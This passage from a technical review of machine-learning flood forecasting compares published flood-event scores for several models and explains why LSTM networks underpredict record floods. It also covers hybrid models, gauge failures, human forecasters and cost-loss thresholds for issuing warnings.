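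### Which rules are fairer?

Using separate flood thresholds for the model and the river corrects for a constant bias. Suppose a model always predicts 80% of the true flow. If a river's ten-year flood is 100 cubic metres per second, the model's own ten-year flood is 80. When the river reaches 110, the model predicts 88, which counts as a hit because it exceeds the model's threshold, though it would be a miss if judged against the river's. A forecaster who knew about the bias would issue the right warning.

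But the same rule can also count a perfect forecast as wrong. Suppose the river's threshold is 100 and the model's is 90, and the model correctly predicts a peak of 95. This counts as a false alarm because the peak is above the model's threshold but below the river's. On balance, the separate thresholds helped Google's model. Li and colleagues found that using the measured thresholds generally lowered its F1 score, except for one-year floods.

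ECMWF defends separate thresholds for live warnings because its forecasters would issue an alert when AIFL exceeds the model's own calibrated level. A river without a gauge also has no measured threshold to use. Li and colleagues accept that modelled thresholds have legitimate uses, but they object to relying on them alone to support a claim about real-world warnings when measurements are available to check it.

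That objection seems right, particularly where the forecast has to give an actual water level, because streets flood and gates close at specific levels. Knowing that a flow is unusually large compared with the model's other forecasts may be enough to alert an aid agency, but an engineer deciding whether water will overtop a wall needs the actual flow, or a correction tested on that river.

Requiring a same-day match instead of one within two days, while keeping the separate thresholds, cut the median F1 for five-year floods from about 0.42 to under 0.20. The two-day allowance is hard to defend for a nowcast on a small river, where the flood may be over before the model shows it. It matters much less on a very large river, where high water can last for weeks. Nearing and colleagues applied the same two-day window to basins ranging from 2 square kilometres to 4.7 million.

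Same-day scoring, however, requires more precise timing than daily data can provide. If a river crosses its threshold at 11 p.m. and the model predicts the crossing two hours later, the forecast is scored as a day late. ECMWF notes that its weather data use days in Universal Time while many gauges record local days, so even a perfectly timed forecast can have a different date from the flood. Allowing a difference of one day either way would be a sensible compromise for many rivers, and would probably put the share of missed ten-year floods between 66% and 94%.

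Li and colleagues also argue that a model with such scores on gauged rivers can't be trusted on ungauged ones. This argument is weaker, because Google had kept those rivers' gauge records out of the training data, so the recalculated scores already show how the model performs on ungauged rivers. The model would probably do better on rivers whose records it was trained on.

The dispute over rarity is partly about what counts as "extreme". Flood agencies need to plan for events much larger than a ten-year flood. Li and colleagues point out that Zambia's plan for acting ahead of floods uses a 20-year threshold. Whether a flood is a 20-year or a 50-year event can also determine how many people need to evacuate.

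The evidence on these larger floods is limited, however, because only about 260 of the 5,065 basins had a 100-year flood in their records. If each had one, the model caught about 16 of them, and sampling error alone means its true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 10%. Which floods count as 100-year floods is also uncertain. The rivers in Google's dataset have an average of 27 years of data, so roughly a quarter of them should have had a 100-year flood, but only about 5% are recorded as having had one. One likely reason is that a huge flood in a short record raises the estimate of the 100-year level, sometimes above the flood itself.

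### The choice of benchmark

Google's model still beat GloFAS under the strict rules, because GloFAS's scores fell too. Li and colleagues accept this but consider GloFAS too weak a benchmark to show that a model is ready for use. GloFAS gives broad guidance across the world, and many countries rely instead on models calibrated to their own rivers. Li and colleagues propose also comparing a global model with continental and regional systems.

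Nearing and colleagues compared their model with GloFAS because it was the leading real-time system with global coverage, and they aimed to improve forecasts where little else exists. For a country with no forecasting service, a model that beats GloFAS is an improvement, even if its scores are low. A country with a good national service learns little from this comparison and would need to see the model tested against its own models and forecasters.

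Local data can make the task far easier. The model in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (Bertoli, Schröter and colleagues, 2026) detected 87% of flow peaks in 857 catchments in and around Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the Czech Republic, with a false-alarm rate of 13%. It used recent measured flows as well as rainfall, and predicted only one six-hour step ahead. Google's model had no flow measurements to start from, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a town with a working river gauge should use its readings.

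### No event scores for Google's current model

Nearing and colleagues gave Li and colleagues feedback on a draft of the reassessment. Google does not appear to have published a reply.

Version 2 has since replaced the model at the centre of the dispute, so none of these percentages describes the forecasts now on Flood Hub. The new forecasts may be better, but Cohen and colleagues evaluated version 2 with the NSE and the Kling–Gupta efficiency, and did not report how many floods it missed or how many false alarms it raised.

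This became a main criticism when the journal opened the paper by Cohen and colleagues to public review. Both referees asked for evidence on flood peaks or a clear statement that there was none. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, hydrologists at BOKU University in Vienna, pointed out that Google had counted events for version 1 but not for its successor. They suggested reporting the share of floods caught, the share of false alarms, and errors in the size and timing of peaks. They thought most of the analyses they proposed could be done with data Google had already released. Google had not posted a response on the review page by 3 November 2026.

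### Event scores for AIFL

ECMWF scored AIFL on 2,003 rivers from 2021 to September 2024, with both kinds of threshold, same-day timing and rainfall predicted one day ahead.

| Return period | Floods caught, separate thresholds | Predictions that were false, separate thresholds | Floods caught, measured thresholds | Predictions that were false, measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 39% | 15% | 50% | 58% |
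| 5 years | 14% | 14% | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With separate thresholds, AIFL gives no false alarms for floods with a return period of ten years or more, but it also catches none of these floods. ECMWF describes the model as conservative and acknowledges that its low false-alarm figures are partly due to the scoring. In its conclusion, ECMWF writes that AIFL caught a third of 50-year floods, which contradicts the zero hits in its own results.

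At 20 years, with measured thresholds, the model reportedly caught no floods, yet 12% of its predictions were correct. A single pooled count couldn't give both results. The figures are probably averages or medians across rivers, in which case a zero would mean that the typical river had no hits, though a few rivers may have had some.

ECMWF does not report how many floods lie behind each row. If the thresholds are accurate and the 3.75-year period was average, the 2,003 rivers would be expected to have had roughly 750 10-year floods, 375 20-year floods and 150 50-year floods. Most rivers would have had no 50-year flood in that time.

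Under similarly strict rules, the figure for ten-year floods is 25% for AIFL and 6% for Google's version 1. This difference doesn't show that AIFL is better at detecting floods, because ECMWF tested it on rivers it had trained on, though in different years, and probably averaged the results differently.

### Hapi and the 500-year flood

Hapi has much higher event scores, and they cover rarer floods. Zhang and colleagues tested it over January to November 2024 against several other forecasts, including a "persistence" forecast that repeats the last known flow. The table gives the F1 scores for Hapi and persistence.

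| Return period | Hapi, 24 hours | Persistence, 24 hours | Hapi, 72 hours | Persistence, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.863 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.590 |
| 10 years | 0.700 | 0.627 | 0.502 | 0.334 |
| 100 years | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.208 | 0.140 |
| 200 years | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.153 | 0.110 |
| 500 years | 0.367 | 0.431 | 0.101 | 0.076 |

Several features of the test made high scores easier to reach. Hapi received a reconstruction of the actual weather for the days it was predicting. It also started from GloFAS's reconstruction of the current flow and was scored against GloFAS's reconstruction of later flows. Zhang and colleagues compared Hapi with real gauges too, but only on continuous scores such as the NSE. The F1 values therefore measure how well one model predicts another's output when it is given the weather in advance.

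Persistence, which repeats yesterday's flow, can never warn that a river is about to flood. It still matches or beats Hapi a day ahead for floods with return periods of 100 years or more, because the test counts every day above the threshold. If a river stays above its 100-year level for three days, persistence misses the first day, which matters most for a warning, and catches the next two.

During Hurricane Helene in September 2024, Hapi badly underestimated the largest flows in the southern Appalachians. In the grid cells with the highest flows, its median forecast was 42% of the reference value a day ahead and 19% three days ahead. GloFAS did worse, at 26% and 12%, although it had to use forecast weather. On large rivers, Hapi's F1 score for 100-year floods three days ahead was only 0.013.

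The results for 200-year and 500-year floods rest on very few events. The median grid cell had no more than two in the test period. The grid has 414,795 cells, but one storm can flood thousands of neighbouring cells at once, so there are far fewer independent events than cells. The thresholds come from 44 years of simulated flows, so the 500-year level is extrapolated to 11 times the length of the record. Zhang and colleagues call these results exploratory and did not test whether the differences between models are statistically significant.

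## Why models underpredict floods larger than those they learned from

During Hurricane Helene, Hapi's median forecast for the highest flows was less than half the reference value. Learned models often underpredict the largest floods. A standard LSTM does so partly because its maximum output is fixed once training ends, however much rain falls.

### The highest flow an LSTM can predict

The simplest output layer is a weighted sum of the hidden values, which all lie between −1 and 1, plus a constant, the bias b. A hidden value with weight w can therefore add no more than |w| to the flow. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive the ceiling for n hidden values:

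maximum flow = b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Suppose a network has three hidden values, with output weights of 20, −12 and 8 and a bias of 5, all in millimetres a day. Its predictions cannot exceed 5 + 20 + 12 + 8 = 45. On a wet day the hidden values might be 0.9, −0.5 and 0.7, which gives 5 + 18 + 6 + 5.6 = 34.6. A much bigger storm could only push them towards 1, −1 and 1, so the prediction would stay below 45 even if the river's flow reached 80. The response flattens well before 45 because tanh flattens. If a cell state doubles from 2 to 4, its tanh rises only from 0.96 to just under 1.

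Google's version 2 predicts a probability distribution instead of a single weighted sum, so this formula doesn't give its ceiling.

### Feeding a network storms it has never met

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) measured this ceiling in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden units, on ten years of data from 196 Swiss catchments. The networks did well in ordinary conditions, with a median NSE of 0.84 on later years. But their average ceiling was 73 millimetres a day, while the largest flow in the training data was 183, from a flood on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005. The training data contained 66 days with flows above the ceiling, so the networks could not reproduce the largest floods they had been trained on.

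A ceiling in millimetres a day is the same for every river the network covers. In a catchment of 100 square kilometres, 73 millimetres a day is about 84 cubic metres per second. Large lowland rivers rarely produce that much water per unit of area, so the limit matters most in small, steep, wet catchments.

The researchers then tested the networks with design storms, the statistical estimates of rare rainfall that engineers use to size bridges and drains. They chose 25 catchments with a weather station in or near them and found 201 days of very heavy rain, between 34 and 139 millimetres. They replaced the rain on those days with design storms that had return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years and lasted one, three or five days. They left all the other weather inputs unchanged.

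In the networks' predictions, each increase in rain added less runoff than the last. In the three one-day storms with the most runoff, the 300-year version had 39% more rain than the 50-year version, but the networks predicted only 6% more flow. Across the storms with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments, they predicted 25% more flow from 43% more rain. The share of rain that ran off fell in their predictions, whereas in real catchments it usually rises in bigger storms because more of the ground is already saturated.

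The highest flow predicted for any design storm was 60 millimetres a day, after 304 millimetres of rain in one day at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland. Baste and colleagues then tried 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for three and five days, far more than any realistic Swiss storm, and the predicted flow still didn't exceed 60 millimetres a day.

Nobody has measured the river's response to these invented storms, so the test can't show how large the errors were. The test also applied rainfall estimates for single points to whole catchments, and changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine that would accompany it. These weaknesses affect the exact numbers more than the main finding, because a predicted flow that barely responds to a much larger storm is implausible whatever the rainfall.

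### How the gates keep new rain out

The obvious explanation is saturation, in which heavy rain drives the cell states so high that tanh is nearly flat. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the tanh of its state had an absolute value of at least 0.9. In the one-day storms, about 50% to 75% of cells were saturated in the most saturated networks. That share hardly changed between the 50-year and 300-year storms, and even 1,000 millimetres of rain in a day didn't saturate every cell.

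The LSTM's update equations help explain this. Each day, the LSTM adds i × g, the input gate times the new information, to a cell's state, and this product can't exceed 1, however heavy the rain. A cell counts as saturated at a state of about 1.5, so one that starts at zero can't saturate in a day. In the three-day storms, the cells had more time to reach that level, and many more of them did.

The gates often let in much less than that maximum. The researchers found that most one-day design storms never reached the cell state, because the input gate filtered out the new rain or the forget gate discarded most of what the cell already held.

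An input gate can do this because its value depends on the day's rain. Suppose training has given one cell an input gate of σ(2 − 0.03 × rainfall in millimetres). The gate is then 0.62 on a day with 50 millimetres of rain and 0.08 on a day with 150 millimetres. If g is close to 1 on both days, the heavier rain adds about an eighth as much to the memory. This setting might cause almost no error in training, where days with 150 millimetres are very rare.

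Rarity also explains why training doesn't raise the ceiling. Only 66 days, about 0.01% of the training data, were above it, and changes that fit those days better can make predictions worse on ordinary ones. Noisy measurements and the use of squared error may also contribute, and Baste and colleagues could not separate these causes. They believe better training could overcome much of the problem, since the output weights are free to grow during training.

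### Tests that favoured the LSTM

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier study of real floods, *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained an LSTM on US rivers using only years in which each river stayed at or below its five-year flood, then tested it on years with larger floods. The LSTM had smaller average errors on peak flows than the Sacramento model, a conceptual model that represents a basin as a few linked water stores and was calibrated on the same years. It also beat the US National Water Model, except on floods with return periods between 25 and 100 years. The National Water Model had an advantage because its calibration had not excluded the large floods.

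Frame and colleagues' LSTM underpredicted the highest 2% of flows in the withheld years. Its median bias was −17%, compared with −31% for the Sacramento model, and they rejected the common fear that learned models are unreliable in extreme events.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 531 US basins that also included a hybrid model. In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of a conceptual model called HBV, which calculate the flow. The LSTM alone had slightly smaller errors than the hybrid for floods with return periods of up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the gap between the two was smaller than the variation between training runs that started from different random numbers. Above the 100-year level, errors were close to 60% for the LSTM, the hybrid and a stand-alone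 HBV model.

The ceiling did affect predictions for some rivers in this test. The LSTM's ceiling was 83.9 millimetres a day, and its highest prediction was 78.9. The hybrid outperformed the LSTM on the rarest floods in a group of wet basins in the Pacific Northwest. Of the ten basins there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's ceiling.

These results are compatible with the Swiss ones. In both American studies, a flood counted as extreme if it was large for its own river. But a single network learned from all the rivers, so a 100-year flood on a dry river could be well within the range of flows the network had learned from wetter ones. An average over hundreds of basins includes few floods near the ceiling. The Swiss study concentrated on the storms with the most runoff, where the ceiling matters most, and used a smaller network trained on fewer catchments.

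The studies also used different standards of comparison. Frame and colleagues compared the LSTM with other models, but even the best available model can predict floods that are much too low. Baste and colleagues compared the LSTM's behaviour with what hydrologists expect when rain increases. The American comparison is the better guide for a large river whose worst plausible flood is far below the ceiling, while the Swiss test is more relevant for a small mountain basin.

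In the American tests, researchers deliberately withheld the largest floods from training, which also made the ceiling on the models' predictions lower than it needed to be. A forecasting agency would train on every flood in its records.

### More rivers and bigger networks

Training on many rivers raises the ceiling considerably. Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 US basins and a separate LSTM on each basin. Over the ten-year test period, only 10 measured daily flows exceeded the shared model's ceiling, compared with more than 6,000 for the single-basin models. A town that trains a model only on its own river is therefore more likely to face floods above the model's ceiling. Training on one river is common in research, and 122 of the 150 papers that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed had used a single catchment.

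Baste and colleagues tried larger networks as well as more data. The table gives flows in millimetres a day. The first row averages the results of five networks, and the others each come from a single network.

| Hidden units | Training catchments | Ceiling | Highest flow in the storm tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Swiss | 120 | 75 | 183 |
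| 256 | Swiss and US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The ceiling rose much faster than the flows the networks predicted. With 256 units and both datasets, the highest prediction was still little more than a third of the largest training flow, and each extra millimetre of rain still added less to the prediction than the one before. Raising the ceiling doesn't help if the gates keep extra rain from increasing the predicted flow.

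Changing the loss function or the LSTM's gates helped even less. A loss function that gave extra weight to the largest error raised the ceiling to about 101, but predicted floods did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. An LSTM variant with exponential input and forget gates, which should have let more of the rainfall signal through, lowered both the ceiling and the predicted peaks.

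Leaving large floods out of training can make a model fail badly on an even larger one. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a neural network that imitates HEC-RAS, a standard program for simulating rivers. On the Mississippi below Vicksburg, the network's accuracy for the record 2011 flood, which was not in the training data, depended heavily on how complete those data were. Holding back part of the data to check the model during training, which is normal practice, was enough to cause a severe failure. An agency could reduce this risk by retraining on the full record once it has settled on a design.

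### Hybrids and water balance

The hybrid has no fixed ceiling on flow. Its LSTM sets parameters, such as how fast each store drains, within limits, but the stores can hold any amount of water. Rain that enters them must evaporate, stay in storage or run off. In the Swiss storms with the most runoff, 39% more rain produced 51% more flow in the hybrid and 6% more in the LSTM alone.

The hybrid responded more plausibly but was still inaccurate on the biggest floods. Its highest prediction in the Swiss experiment was 144 millimetres a day, below the training maximum of 183. Its predicted runoff also rose roughly in proportion to rainfall, whereas real runoff often rises faster. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also found that HBV sends all water through stores that drain gradually, so the floods it predicts after cloudbursts are too low and too long. That may be why the LSTM did better in the dry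 central United States, where heavy rain can run straight off the surface.

Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026), in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models*, added a fast route for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. This barely changed the median NSE (from 0.706 to 0.710) but lowered the errors on flood peaks, especially in smaller and drier basins. On US test basins, the full hybrid's typical peak error for floods above the 100-year level was about 39%, which was 34% lower than the 59% error of an hourly LSTM. The comparison favours the hybrid to an unknown extent, because the two models used different rainfall data.

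Where the neural network sits in a hybrid also matters. Kapoor and Chandra (2025) acknowledge in *QDeepGR4J* that their earlier hybrid performed poorly on extreme flows. In that design, a conceptual model calculated soil moisture but a neural network produced the final flow, so the water balance did not control the result. Their new version gives each forecast a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The range can alert a forecaster to a possible flood above the central estimate, but its upper end also comes from networks trained on the same limited record.

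Another approach is to build water balance into the LSTM. The mass-conserving LSTM that Frame and colleagues tested accounts for all rainfall, with one cell for water that never reaches the gauge, such as evaporation. It did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the withheld floods, with a median bias of −24% for the highest flows. The researchers had expected mass conservation to help in unusually large storms, when an ordinary LSTM could lose the excess water. Conserving water prevents that loss, but the model can still store too much water or release it too slowly.

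Physical equations do not guarantee physical behaviour either. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 32 hydrological models conserve water, energy and momentum. Process-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. One test enlarges the biggest storm in a record up to tenfold and requires at least 10% of the added rain to run off. A pre-trained flood-forecasting LSTM turned only 35 of 526 added millimetres of rain into runoff, or about 7%. The Swiss experiment independently found the same fault.

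### Inventing the missing floods

Baste and colleagues suggest adding simulated floods when the record has too few large ones, though they did not test this idea. A weather generator, a program that produces realistic artificial weather, would supply the storms, and a classical hydrological model would calculate the resulting flows. A network trained on these results would have many examples of extreme floods.

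Training on artificial floods could raise the highest flow the network can predict and adjust its gates to let heavy rainfall inputs through. But the flows in those floods would come from the classical model and include its errors. If that model spread the runoff from a cloudburst over too many hours, the network would learn to do the same. Researchers would still need to test the network on real floods kept out of training to find out whether the artificial ones had helped.

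Large language models have the same problem. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a system in which language models forecast floods partly by comparing them with a library of past cases. All five models tested underestimated the largest flood on record, even with added rules for extrapolating beyond the library.

### When the measurements are wrong

Even a network with no ceiling on its predictions would underpredict if the recorded rain was too low. In two very large Oregon floods that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined, more water passed the river gauge than the rainfall record showed falling on the basin. A hybrid that conserves water can't add the missing water. An ordinary LSTM, which doesn't have to conserve water, can learn to correct for rainfall records that are regularly too low. Melting snow could also have supplied the extra water in Oregon, in which case HBV's snow calculation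 was at fault.

River gauges are least reliable in the most severe floods. Fast water and debris can wreck them, and silt can block a sensor so that its readings drift or stick. In July 2021, flooding on the Ahr in western Germany destroyed the gauge at Altenahr before the river peaked. Forecasters lost the readings they needed to check and correct their predictions there, and hydrologists had to reconstruct the peak afterwards.

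The effect of losing a gauge depends on the model. Google's version 2 doesn't use current river levels, so losing the gauge wouldn't change its forecast, but nobody could check that forecast against the measured level. A model that starts from the latest measured flow would lose one of its most useful inputs. A stuck gauge could be worse than one that stops reporting, because its readings would be plausible but would falsely show that the river had stopped rising.

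Gauge failures also affect later models. If gauges tend to fail near the peak of large floods, the training data will lack those peaks or contain values that are too low. Training on these data tends to reduce the largest flood a model can predict.

Many rivers have no gauge. In July 2025, intense overnight rain in the Texas Hill Country turned the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive flood within hours. Yang and colleagues note that the flood developed in small, steep basins on an unmonitored branch.

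### When the river or the climate changes

Most gauges measure the water level, and hydrologists convert it to discharge with a rating curve, a table or graph that links the two at that site. A flood can scour the riverbed or fill it with gravel, which changes the relation. Suppose a flow of 300 cubic metres per second used to bring the river to 4.0 metres, but gravel has since raised the bed and the same flow now reaches 4.5 metres. Even if a model forecast the discharge perfectly, the old curve would put the water half a metre too low. The forecast would then show the river staying below the top of a 4.2-metre wall that it would actually overflow.

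A new dam changes a river's discharge. A network trained on the river before construction will predict too much water while the reservoir fills and too little when operators release it during a storm. More training data from before the dam won't help. The hybrid that Yang and colleagues built also leaves out reservoir operations, which they list as a gap to fill.

A levee breach can alter a flood within minutes. Water leaves the channel and lowers the peak downstream, so a forecast for the downstream gauge may be too high while the land behind the levee is under water. A model that receives only weather and fixed basin attributes has no input that indicates the breach. If the event later enters the training data uncorrected, the network may learn to predict only a moderate flood from an extreme storm.

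Climate change gradually affects every basin, and heavier storms will bring more floods close to the highest flow a network can predict. Training on many rivers offers some protection, because a basin that becomes wetter may start to resemble an already wet basin in the data. Kratzert and colleagues argue for large, varied training sets on this basis. The argument is weaker for the wettest basins, because there may be no wetter basin for the network to learn from.

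A network can also learn the wrong response to warming. In one test, Li and colleagues kept the rain the same and made the air 3 °C warmer, which should reduce runoff because more water evaporates. The flood-forecasting LSTM failed this test. In historical records, temperature varies with season, snow and rainfall, so a network can predict past flows well without learning the separate effect of heat.

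Flood thresholds have the same problem. Frame and colleagues point out that hydrologists have no agreed way to adjust return periods for changes in climate or land use. Even an accurate flow forecast could therefore lead to the wrong warning if the agency compares it with a 100-year level calculated from records of an earlier climate.

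## Human forecasters, automated forecasts and the decision to warn

A machine-learning model keeps producing forecasts as usual when it receives bad rainfall data or when a dam has been built since it was trained. A person may notice that something is wrong, so forecasters still review most official river forecasts. Someone then has to decide whether the forecast justifies a warning.

### What a forecaster changes during a flood

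Suppose a model puts a river at 2.0 metres and the gauge shows 2.4. More rain may have fallen than the rain gauges caught, the ground may be wetter than the model assumes, or debris may have disturbed the river gauge. Each explanation leads to a different forecast for tomorrow. Missed rain sends one extra pulse of water down the river. Wet ground will also turn more of tomorrow's rain into runoff. If the river gauge is wrong, the forecast doesn't need to change.

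Forecasters at the US National Weather Service make such corrections through modifications, or "mods". According to *An Economic Impact Assessment of the Use of Earth Observation Information*, by Bernknopf, Kuwayama and colleagues, a mod can change the amount of precipitation, whether it falls as rain or snow, the extent of the snow cover, how fast the snow melts, the water in each of the model's stores, and the runoff. The choice between rain and snow can matter as much as the amount. Suppose 40% of a mountain basin lies below 1,500 metres and 60% below 1,800 metres. If a forecaster raises the height at which rain turns to snow from 1,500 to 1,800 metres, the area receiving rain in the model grows by half.

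Forecasters can use information that the model has no input for, such as a phone call from a dam operator or a report of an ice jam. At the North Central River Forecast Center, which covers parts of nine states, hydrologists check and adjust the models every day. The centre sends its forecast to the local weather office, which releases it to the public.

The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) describes manual adjustment of forecasts as labour-intensive and difficult to scale up in an emergency, when forecasters must attend to many rivers at once. Forecasters also need years of experience, and they rarely write down why they made an adjustment, so that reasoning is hard to teach or test.

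*Community HydroAgent* describes an attempt to make that reasoning explicit. A language model compares the coming flood with similar past ones, estimates a range for its peak and volume, and uses the range to choose settings for a conventional hydrological model. The workflow stops three times for an expert's approval, and people review the warning before it goes out. In tests on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peak fell within the estimated range, give or take 5%, in 10 of 14 floods. When the researchers removed the language model's judgement, the median Kling–Gupta score fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.66. The gain is modest, but the written steps let another forecaster see why the system chose its settings.

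### Two comparisons with official forecasts

Most studies compare learned models with simulations of the past. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the real forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center, which combines conventional models with forecasters' adjustments. The comparison covered 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, with lead times of 1 to 96 hours. The official forecasts were better overall, for both flow and flood alerts. Eos reports that the learned models could do better at very short lead times, but that their accuracy declined quickly as lead time increased.

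The learned models performed worse than the forecasters even when the researchers gave them the rain that actually fell, while the forecasters worked with biased weather forecasts. Bad rainfall predictions therefore can't explain the result. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise, but the official system also uses different hydrological models, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the advantage came from people. Running the official models without any adjustments would help separate the forecasters' contribution from that of the models.

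McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite pattern when they compared a neural network with official National Weather Service flood forecasts in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*. The human forecaster was more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. In the preprint, *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Interpretable Operational Flood Forecasting*, the network overtook the forecaster at 18 hours, and both used the same imperfect rainfall forecast.

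| | California and Nevada study | Knowledge-guided network study |
|---|---|---|
| Rain given to the learned model | Observed rain, in the test that favoured it most | The same forecast as the human forecaster |
| Shortest lead times | Learned models could win | Forecaster won for 12–18 hours |
| Longer lead times | Official forecasts won, up to 96 hours | Network won |

*Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which three linked LSTMs process six months of rainfall, temperature and measured flow. One tracks rapid changes, another slower ones, and the last the slowest, such as a growing snowpack. The network combines their results into an estimate of the basin's current state. A fourth LSTM starts from that state and uses the forecast weather to predict flow for the next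 seven days in six-hour steps.

In tests on 14 basins in the North Central region over roughly 2012 to 2019, the model had a mean Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the National Weather Service's process-based model run without a forecaster. About three-quarters of that gain came from four basins where the process-based model scored 0.24 or less. The average gain in the other ten was only about 0.09.

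These scores also suggest that forecasters' adjustments improve accuracy considerably. The unadjusted model was usually less accurate than the network, but a forecaster using a process-based model was more accurate than the network for at least the first 12 hours. This inference is tentative because the two papers scored forecasts differently and may not cover the same basins.

### Why the comparisons disagree

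The choice of learned model probably matters most. Ghosh and colleagues tested six designs that all received recent flow measurements, and their mean NSE ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. The learned models' worse performance in California therefore doesn't show that every learned model would have done worse there. Adding recent measurements also raised the mean NSE of an ordinary LSTM from 0.62 to 0.73, a bigger gain than came from then replacing that model with the knowledge-guided network.

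Differences between the rivers may also have contributed. On a flat Midwestern river, much of the water that will pass a town in three days may already be in the snow, the soil or the channel upstream, so a network that estimates this stored water well has an advantage. Ghosh and colleagues found that their network improved most on the simpler LSTM in cold, dry basins where little of the rain reaches the river. In California's steep basins, flow depends more on rain that has yet to fall. But that dependence should have helped the learned models that received the observed rain, so the rivers can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters' knowledge of planned dam releases is another possible explanation.

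The studies also used different measures. The California study scored flow and counted flood alerts, while Ghosh and colleagues scored only flow, using the NSE. A higher NSE does not necessarily mean better flood warnings.

Both comparisons favour the official forecast only at lead times from just beyond the shortest to about 12 hours. For longer lead times, an agency would need to run a learned model alongside its own forecasts for several flood seasons and count the floods each one predicted. It could also test a third option, in which forecasters see the network's output before they issue their own forecasts. The Minnesota team is aiming for something like this, and in March 2026 was still working to make the network operational and available to forecasters.

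### Correcting the National Water Model

Forecasters can't adjust every river's forecast by hand. The US National Water Model predicts flow on more than 2.7 million stretches of river, compared with a historical network of about 4,000 gauges (Tran, Huan and colleagues, *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision‐Making and Community Actions*, 2026).

*AI Improves the Accuracy, Reliability, and Economic Value of Continental-Scale Flood Predictions* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Errorcastnet, a neural network that automatically corrects the National Water Model's forecasts. It learns to predict the model's errors from past forecasts and measurements. If the model forecasts 200 cubic metres per second and Errorcastnet predicts that this is 60 too low, the corrected forecast is 260. Errorcastnet also estimates the remaining uncertainty, and can produce a set of possible forecasts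 for the whole country in minutes. It improved accuracy at lead times of 1 to 10 days.

AGU's *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold* (2025) reports that Errorcastnet makes the National Water Model's flood predictions four to six times more accurate. The gain is large, but the baseline is weak, because the National Water Model runs without forecasters' adjustments and a plain LSTM had already beaten it on most sizes of flood in an earlier American test. The result therefore doesn't show that Errorcastnet would beat a River Forecast Center. The improvement is also harder to check on rivers without gauges, where nobody can measure the error.

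The researchers argue for keeping the process-based model. The lead researcher, Vinh Ngoc Tran, told AGU that pure AI models perform poorly on floods, and the team found that Google's forecasts generally underpredicted flood flows. The press release attributes this partly to missing information about the landscape, although Google's river model uses data on soils and land cover. Another possible reason is that an LSTM cannot predict flows above a certain limit.

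### When a probability justifies acting

A forecast with a stated uncertainty can give the chance of a flood, such as 10%. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent, and p the probability of a flood. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Waiting costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, so its average cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

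C < p × L, or equivalently p > C / L.

Suppose a town can put up temporary barriers for $50,000 and prevent $1 million of damage if a flood comes. The barriers are worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above 50,000 / 1,000,000, or 5%. If the chance is 10%, going without them would lead to $100,000 of damage on average, so the town should act. Over 100 such forecasts, putting up the barriers every time would cost $5 million and prevent about $10 million of damage from about ten floods. If the chance were 3%, the barriers would still cost $5 million but would prevent only about $3 million of damage, so it would be cheaper to go without them.

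A factory that would lose $400,000 by shutting down, and would prevent the same $1 million of damage by doing so, has a threshold of 40%. With a 10% chance of flooding, the town should put up its barriers and the factory should keep working. A published probability lets each of them apply its own threshold, which a single yes-or-no warning does not.

L should be a realistic estimate of the loss avoided. If the barriers would stop only 60% of the damage, the town avoids a loss of $600,000 and its threshold rises to 8.3%. L also depends on lead time. Bernknopf and colleagues cite a US Army Corps of Engineers estimate that 48 hours' warning could reduce flood damage in New Jersey's Passaic basin by up to 35%. When lives are at risk, L is much larger and the threshold much lower, though putting a figure on L is then partly an ethical judgement.

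The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for a better forecast. Suppose the town could wait until tomorrow, when the forecast would be certain but the barriers would cost $80,000 because of the rush. The town would then pay the $80,000 only if a flood was coming, so waiting would cost p × $80,000 on average. Acting today would be cheaper only if p was above 62.5%. Real forecasts don't become certain overnight, so the right threshold for acting today would lie between 5% and 62.5%.

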